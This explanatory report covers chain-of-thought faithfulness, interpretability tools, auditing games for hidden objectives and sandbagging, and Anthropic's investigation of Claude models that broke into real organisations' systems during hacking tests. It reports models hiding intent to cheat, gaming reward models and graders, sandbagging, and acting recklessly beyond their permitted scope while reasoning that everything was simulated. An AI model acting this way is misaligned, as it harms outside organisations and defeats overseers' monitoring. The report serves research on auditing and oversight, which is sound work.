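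Tests that plant hints, such as a professor's opinion, could exaggerate the problem, since few real questions include them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithfulness without such hints. It asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. If a model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, those arguments can't be what decided its answers. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

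This is the same Claude model that failed to mention three in four of the hints. The two results are compatible because their denominators differ. The hint test counts only cases in which something improper changed the answer, while the other test counts all pairs and detects unfaithfulness only when it leads to a contradiction. A model with a consistent bias against self-employed applicants would never contradict itself, so it would pass the second test.

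Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) defend chains of thought in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work something out before a hint revealed the answer. The models then nearly always included this working in their chains of thought. This suggests that a chain of thought is most reliable when the model needs it to reach its answer. If an AI agent carries out a complicated plan, staff therefore have a good chance of finding the plan in its reasoning. They may find no trace of a slight prejudice in a credit assessment, because the model doesn't need to work anything out to apply it.

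However, how much a model needs to write down is changing. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a reader is less likely to catch a problem.

### Reasoning text that affected the reward

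Training can also make a chain of thought less trustworthy. Suppose a model in training has to write a program that passes some tests. It writes in its chain of thought, "I can't solve this, so I'll hard-code the expected results", and does so. If the grader sees only the program, the reward doesn't depend on what the model writes there. But if the grader also sees that sentence and lowers the score for it, the model can score better either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. After such training, a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat.

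In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from the grader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, admits that the company had repeatedly failed to do so. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes its estimates of the share of training episodes in which reasoning text leaked into the calculation of the reward:

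| Model | Estimated share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic says it had believed that almost all the leaks were closed, but then found more. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%, according to a news item on Webull. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier disclosures. One concerned a small number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The other concerned an error that went unnoticed for a long time, exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought, and affected two other models. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier error.

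It is hard to know how much damage a leak of 2.7% does, because the figure doesn't show how often the grader reacted to the reasoning, and in many episodes the reasoning may have contained nothing to penalise. But OpenAI's goblins show that a reward applied in one setting can change a model's behaviour in others. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, Anthropic believes the leaks substantially damaged monitorability in Mythos Preview, based on results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a monitor can catch a model carrying out a hidden side task. Anthropic found no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful, but faithfulness tests disagree by 13 points on the same kind of data, so they could easily miss a small effect.

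A bank that uses one of these models can't tell from the transcripts whether the reasoning affected the reward, because they look the same either way. It has to rely on the developer to notice and disclose the leak.

### Tracing the steps inside

Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model writes. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used *attribution graphs* to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular outputs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the concepts active inside a model during one response, with arrows showing how strongly each concept influences the others and the next word.

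To make an attribution graph, the researchers first train a substitute for part of the network. It imitates that part's outputs, but its units, called features, each tend to represent one recognisable concept. The researchers run the prompt, record which features are active and calculate how much each contributes to the rest. Most connections are negligible, so they remove those. They then group similar features and label the groups by hand. The graph also contains error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.

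For example, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". To test whether the graph was faithful, they replaced the activity for "Texas" in the original model with the activity for "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". The output changed as the graph predicted, which would be unlikely if the graph were merely a plausible story.

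The method also revealed a false explanation by the model. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the 6 and the 9 and carried the 1. It had learned this explanation from the way people describe addition in its training data, although it adds differently itself.

Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs of a model's processes gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs left out much of what the model was doing. The graphs don't show, for instance, how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. These claims are more modest than those in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, which presented the research as letting scientists watch a model's processes "unfold in real time".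 Anthropic also said that understanding the graph for a prompt of only a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. A bank that receives hundreds of applications a day could not do this for each refusal, and it might not be able to do it at all for a file of several pages.

### Translating activity into sentences

By 2026 Anthropic had a faster method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It starts from an activation, the long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in a text. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a few paragraphs of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, estimates the original numbers from the English alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the estimates as close as possible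 to the originals.

The autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The descriptions therefore carry most of the information in the activation but lose a good deal.

The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may produce text that is plausible but false. Its training rewards text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. This is a better incentive than pleasing a reader, but it does not directly reward truth or even readability. The descriptions do contain falsehoods. For example, if a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. The researchers find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points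 in the text. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important conclusions by other means.

The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was going to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, then converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. When they made this change strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled (one was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). The description had captured some of what influenced the rhyme, but not all of it.

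A more useful case came from an early version of the same model, which sometimes replied in Russian to a question in English. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, well before any Russian appeared in the reply. One prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference. The descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. Like the goblin investigation, this one uncovered a fault that the developer could correct. Here, the investigators learned what to look for from the internal readout, so they did not have to start with a suspicious word.

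Such readouts can also contradict a chain of thought. *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes one case from Anthropic's August report. An agent's written reasoning described an action as harmless, while the readout indicated that the agent was looking for a way around a restriction. Readouts also contain errors, so the disagreement alone doesn't settle what happened, but the form of the agent's request also pointed to evasion.

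Anthropic's researchers are still revising these methods every few months. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the "J-lens", a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original averages over many positions in many texts, some of which add enough noise to spoil the result. The new version sorts the model's activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

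Lindsey writes in his December 2026 update that the team wants to use such tools to monitor models by their internal activity, as well as to investigate incidents afterwards. But the tools don't guarantee that an investigation will find an answer. Anthropic investigated its models' intrusions into outside computer systems and could not identify a single root cause.

Banks have little access to these methods, because inspecting a model's internals requires its activations, and a bank that rents a model over the internet gets only text. A bank that runs a model with public weights could use the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released, along with the autoencoders they have trained for several such models. It would then need someone who can recognise when an explanation contains invented details.

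## Can a developer find misbehaviour in its own models?

Attribution scores, chains of thought and internal readouts help to explain an output that somebody has already noticed. But a developer also has to notice that its model is doing something wrong, and if a search finds nothing, either the model is fine or the search missed the problem. Researchers can tell which only if they know the answer in advance, so they plant a fault in a model and see whether other people can find it.

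### Auditing games

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Researchers at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know what it was then investigated the model. The researchers called this an auditing game.

The model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which supply the reward signal when a developer trains another model. A reward model can favour something that nobody wanted, much as OpenAI's Nerdy reward favoured goblins. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes how Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test model from a publicly available one. The model first learned from documents describing 52 such flaws, including a preference for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and chocolate in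 recipes. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws. Finally, they had another AI interrogate the model and trained the model not to reveal its objective. The rebuilt model also exploited flaws that the second stage had left out, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained on.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the team that failed could only send the model requests and read its replies, while the other three could also examine its weights and training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the teams' success largely to the samples of training data. Those data included the documents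 about reward models, so a team with a good search tool could find text that came close to stating the objective.

A bank that rents a model over the internet has the same kind of access as the losing team, and probably less expertise. Unusual prompts might help it a little. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of outputs revealed something about the flaws when the model was made to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 11.4% did when it was made to continue a third-person description of the assistant. Both methods nearly always failed on the rebuilt model.

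But how much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit other models, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's internal activity it had access to. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting that a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. The models in both experiments were tiny, so the results may not hold for language models. But they suggest that a bank could measure a gap in refusals without access to the internals if it used enough test applications, even if it couldn't discover a hidden objective that way.

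### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. For Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, researchers built AI agents that could play the same game many times. An agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. (They had also used this game while developing the agent, so these figures may be too favourable.)

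Another agent only had to write a test for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and surfaced 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them. The difference between 13% and 88% suggests that testing for a fault is much easier than thinking of it.

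AuditBench is a larger set of such puzzles, with 56 models covering 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It may submit up to ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

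The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat window. The best tool, which had another model write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading internal activity helped less. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Average success on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on the plain chat window by more than 2.1 percentage points.

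The agents often failed to use the evidence they had. Some had summaries of conversations in which a model became steadily more enthusiastic, but concluded that the model was a flatterer. Others investigated a model that cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. A readout of its internal activity listed the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to come up with the right hypothesis.

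In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to supply the hypothesis themselves. They trained a known behaviour into each of hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single set of extra weights that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach these weights to another version of the model and ask it what it has learned. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58% for its best one, so the improvement may be very small.

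They also tried the tool on the rebuilt model from the auditing game. The model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the tool, but they never revealed the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from a reward model. An auditor would have learned about individual biases, such as the film recommendations and the decimal places, but not what connected them.

### False alarms and lost evidence

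An auditor who suspects every model will catch all the bad ones, so a fair test must include harmless models too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. The auditors received five models. Two were sandbagging, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. The auditors classified one model correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three harmless models. When they could also train the models, they got two right, which is still below the average of two and a half they would have got by tossing a coin for each model.

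Anthropic's own staff did better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit the company runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, had two hours to review the results without knowing which model was which. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

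The automated auditor would have caught only one saboteur by itself. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations from the other two models, but these flags did not stand out in the overall reports and average scores. If 20 of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for misconduct and the rest scored 1, those 20 would raise the average by less than 0.1. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

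Treutlein and colleagues say they tested only overt sabotage. A model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if it recognised audits and behaved well during them.

### Would the same methods find a natural fault?

The auditors in these games knew there was, or might well be, a planted fault, and somebody could tell them afterwards whether they were right. The auditor of a new model doesn't know whether it has a serious fault, what kind to look for, or when to stop looking.

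Planted faults may also leave clearer traces. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with brief extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and recognisable part of what a model represents. A fault that grows out of the whole of training could be spread more widely. The training data in the Marks game also contained a description of the fault, whereas no document in OpenAI's training data explained that a reward for playfulness was producing goblins.

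One experiment by Shenoy and colleagues comes closer to the natural case. The model reported a hidden behaviour in 22% to 26% of its answers when they added the behaviour after training their tool, but in only 8% to 10% when it was already in the model from which they made all the copies. Developers worry mainly about the second situation, where the fault is in the model they started with and they have no clean version for comparison.

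Natural faults could be easier to find in other respects. The researchers trained most of these test models to conceal their behaviour, whereas the goblins appeared openly in the output of OpenAI's models. Taylor and colleagues also note that a model that reasons in writing about underperforming might be easier to catch than their models, which underperformed by habit.

Developers do catch some natural faults. Anthropic says that its conversation agent found behaviours that the company later described in the system card for Claude 4, the report released with the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, which was still in training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to impress a grader, and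 undid three days of training. But as with the goblins, a published success doesn't show how many faults went unnoticed, and later that year Anthropic learned of some that it had missed.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the check found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations.

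The models had been doing hacking exercises that required retrieving a piece of secret information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down.

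Anthropic found these incidents by searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Yet the company had mostly relied on automated reviews of samples, and it admits that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, particularly those built by outside firms. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's own files for about three months.

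The July search was also incomplete. Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, it used an AI agent to search them, and the agent missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the batch in August while gathering files for METR, which was going to investigate independently. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The command for giving up didn't work because of another configuration error, and after several more attempts to quit, the model broke into an outside system.

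Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed all of these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This result is reassuring, but finding four known incidents isn't a demanding test of a search. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Using one Claude model to review another also carries a risk. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed,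 it flagged about 50%. The reviewers in the large search did identify this incident, so they weren't misled in the same way, but other incidents might have misled them.

### From confusion to recklessness

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) In Anthropic's view, the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised it was attacking a real company.

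Anthropic's assessment, published on 9 September, was harsher. It identified biased reasoning and recklessness in the models themselves. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness means being willing to do harm to complete a task. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

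The revision affects what the developer has to fix. Closing the internet connection and correcting the instructions would have been enough if the models had only been misinformed. If they were also biased and reckless, they could do similar damage in other settings, so the developer has to change how it trains them.

### Four ways to question a transcript

The July diagnosis came mainly from reading what the models had written. In September, Anthropic's investigators read the models' reasoning more systematically and combined this with other methods.

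At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that a website seemed to be on the real internet, and that continuing would then be a real and unacceptable attack. In its next step, it concluded that it was probably in a simulation after all. The investigators found that it clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. They then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the transcript. These copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

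The investigators also cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question, such as whether the model's actions could affect real people, and recorded the answer. Around the time it settled on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% within the next couple of hundred steps and later to almost nothing, although the evidence that the internet was real kept growing. The model was also more forthcoming when the question included a promise that its answer would stay private (27% of answers, against 13%).

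The answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that had attacked the company with the similar name, said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation. When the investigators then asked who had granted this and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not, so the first question alone would have misled them.

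In the third method, resampling, the investigators went back to a point in the transcript, changed some of the evidence and ran the model again many times to see whether it acted differently. This method doesn't depend on the model's descriptions of itself.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | Acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time |
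| | Signs that the system was real | Still about 45% |
| | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the same route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's site 69% of the time |
| | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
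| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time |
| | A made-up name in place of the real company's | 0% |
| | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real | 100% |

These results come close to explaining the behaviour in the strict sense, because they show what would have changed it. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference, but a lack of permission did change its behaviour. Adding signs of reality raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed what the model did. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. A plain statement that the target was real did stop it, so the belief had some effect, but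 the model needed near certainty before it stopped.

Resampling also undermined the reassuring part of the July report. The internal research model had stopped in the original run, but it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns from that point, so the good behaviour Anthropic first saw was probably luck.

Another experiment suggests why the models carried on. The investigators reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

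Finally, the investigators used the autoencoders described earlier to translate the model's activations into English. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 steps. In 44 of these (19%), the translation indicated that the environment was real, although the model had not written that it was. Some translations of its answers to follow-up questions described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these translations might merely describe the text. The autoencoders also sometimes produce false content. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

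Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a little surprising, since its July mistake came from taking the written reasoning at face value, and the reruns did much to correct it. But the edited evidence in the reruns may not be realistic, and a model that restarts halfway through an attack may continue partly because it has already begun. Other AI models did most of the scoring, and staff could not check all of it by hand. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

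### No single cause, and no warning

Anthropic then tried to trace the biased reasoning back to training, as OpenAI had done with the goblins, but the results were much less clear. Its classifiers found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of training episodes for most of the models it checked, for example when a model argued that breaking a rule was fine because the tests wouldn't detect it. If the rewards were encouraging this reasoning, one would expect the rate to rise during training, but it didn't.

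In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes mostly came from computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The surroundings were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations inclines its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

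The investigators also found that one of Anthropic's decisions had probably made matters worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The training for the other omitted these tasks because staff worried that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

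Flawed practice tasks may also have contributed. Anthropic's automated checks had flagged some of them, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company found several plausible contributors but no single root cause, and it can't say why the problem was particularly severe in Mythos 5.

The audits before release had also given no warning of misconduct this serious. They had found milder forms of both faults, which Anthropic had described in earlier system cards. But the company had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. After the incidents it built a simulated one, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are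 probably too high, because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and models that decided they were in a simulation were correct. Still, a fault this frequent is easy to detect under the right conditions, and the audits missed it because nobody had thought to create them. The auditing agents had the same difficulty in coming up with the right hypothesis.

The intrusions took place during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The tests measured how good the models were at hacking, so the company was looking at their scores and not at whose systems they had broken into.

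Anthropic says that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain this case. Anthropic left it out of the September assessment and planned to assess the test transcripts separately.

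### Known because the developer looked

Still, all this arguably reflects rather well on Anthropic. The two affected organisations it reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so the public would probably never have heard of the intrusions without the search. The company then published a correction that made its models look worse, along with the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse. It would be a mistake to rank developers by the number of incidents they disclose, because a developer that never searched would have a cleaner record than those that searched hardest.

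This is a good defence against a charge of secrecy, but weaker evidence that Anthropic can find misbehaviour in its models. The company started looking because a competitor had disclosed an incident, and it found the missing batch because it was preparing files for an outside evaluator. Its regular audits and monitoring led to neither discovery. Once it knew what to look for, it could search hundreds of millions of transcripts within weeks, and it has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment.

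That helps with the next incident of the same kind, but other faults may leave no such trace. For example, a filter that looks for web addresses would not flag a model that was slightly too harsh on self-employed loan applicants.

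## What must be recorded for a model's action to be reconstructed later?

Anthropic could search for its models' intrusions only because it had kept the transcripts. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic which periods, models and tests the search had covered, what prompts the models had received and what their reasoning showed. Nobody can answer such questions by studying a model's weights, because ordinary use does not change them.

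The same problem arises in ordinary businesses. Suppose an insurer handles home insurance claims with an AI agent, a language model that can also fetch documents and operate other software. A policyholder claims for damage from a leak behind her kitchen wall. On 3 March the agent reads her form and photos, searches the insurer's files for the policy wording, looks up her past claims in a database and recommends refusing the claim. A filter checks the draft letter, a claims handler approves it, and the insurer sends it. In mid-September she writes to ask why the insurer refused, since her policy covers hidden leaks.

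### The contents of an audit trail

To answer her, the insurer needs an audit trail, meaning records made at the time of the decision that let someone reconstruct it later. Each missing record leaves a different question unanswered.

| Item in the record | Question the insurer can't answer without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model recommended the refusal? |
| System prompt version | Had someone told the agent to be stricter about leaks? |
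| Input | Did all her photos reach the agent? |
| Retrieved documents | Which policy wording did the agent read? |
| Tool calls and results | Did the database return somebody else's claims history? |
| Sampling settings | How much did chance affect the output? |
| Filters and their effects | Did other software change the letter or block part of it? |
| Human approval | Who approved the refusal, and what was on their screen? |
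| Time of each step | Did the refusal come before or after a change to the prompt? |

The sampling settings matter because a language model only calculates a probability for each possible next token. Other software then picks a token, and a setting called the temperature determines how often it picks an unlikely one.

In this case the explanation is in the retrieved document: the agent had read last year's policy wording, which excluded hidden leaks. But the insurer can find this out only if it kept a copy of the text or an archive of every version. A log entry of "home policy wording" is not enough if someone has since overwritten the file. The database has the same problem, because a search in September returns the data as it stands in September.

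The model version is harder to record, because the insurer has to rely on what the vendor tells it. *AgentProv* (2026) notes that a vendor may silently substitute another model, compress the advertised one to save money, or add a system prompt that the customer never sees. It also notes that when a model calls a tool, many vendors' systems discard the accompanying text and pass on only the action. Even a complete log of what the insurer received may therefore lack some of what the model wrote.

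A record of human approval can also leave out too much. For example, the entry "Approved by J. Smith, 14:02" doesn't show that Smith opened the file only eight seconds earlier, which may be recorded in another log. To connect the two entries, the insurer needs the same claim number in every log and synchronised clocks. The software around the agent should write all these records, because an agent's own summary of what it did may be as unreliable as its other explanations.

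### Reconstructing, replaying and explaining

Reconstructing a decision means using the records to establish what happened. Replaying it means giving the same model the same inputs and checking whether it does the same thing. Explaining it means stating what caused it.

The insurer's records show that the agent read the wrong wording and then recommended a refusal, but not that the wording caused the refusal, since the agent might have refused anyway because the photos were blurred. A replay that ends in another refusal suggests that the record includes everything important, but it doesn't identify the cause. To identify the cause, the insurer has to run the agent again with the old wording replaced by the correct wording and everything else unchanged. If the agent refuses in 96 of 100 runs with the old wording and in 4 of 100 with the correct wording, the wording made the difference.

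Anthropic's investigators similarly edited the evidence in their transcripts. They also showed that one run isn't enough, because the model that had stopped its attack in the original run rarely did so in the reruns. To replay an agent's actions, the insurer also has to feed it the stored results of each tool call. Otherwise, the replay might read an updated database or send the policyholder a second refusal.

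The insurer often doesn't need to know what caused the refusal. The agent read the wrong wording, and that is reason enough to reopen the claim. The insurer can also search its records for every other refusal in which the agent read the old wording, and reopen those claims without running the model.

### Why a replay may not match

By September the model may no longer be available, because vendors replace their models often (OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about six months) and eventually withdraw the old ones. A replay on the successor tests a different model. If the insurer's software requests the "latest" version, the vendor can switch models overnight without the insurer changing anything. An insurer that runs a model with public weights can keep a copy, but one that rents its model needs a contract that obliges the vendor to keep old versions for disputes.

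The same model can respond differently to the same input. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens partly at random. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable, but in practice it usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

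Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for the word "refuse" is the sum of 100 and four contributions of 0.4. If the computer adds the contributions to 100 one at a time, it gets 100.4 and rounds it back to 100 each time. If it adds the four contributions together first, it gets 1.6, and the total of 101.6 rounds to 102. If "approve" scores 101, the model writes "approve" with the first order and "refuse" with the second. Real computers keep more digits, so the order matters only when two words are nearly tied. But once one word differs, everything after it can differ too, because each new word depends on the words before it.

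Thinking Machines shows that the order of the additions varies mainly because a vendor's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. With only a few requests, for example, it may split each sum among several processors so that none of them is idle. The insurer's claim might have shared a batch with five other requests in March and sixty in September, and that number makes a difference regardless of what the other requests contain. Engineers often blame graphics chips (GPUs) for the varying order, because their many processors work at the same time and may finish in an unpredictable sequence. But when a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, the results are identical down to the last digit.

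To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

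A replay that differs from the original is therefore no evidence that somebody falsified the record. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but the insurer cares more about the decision than the wording. It can replay the claim a hundred times and count the refusals. If the agent refuses 97 times, the original decision was typical, but if it refuses 55 times, the decision was close to a coin toss.

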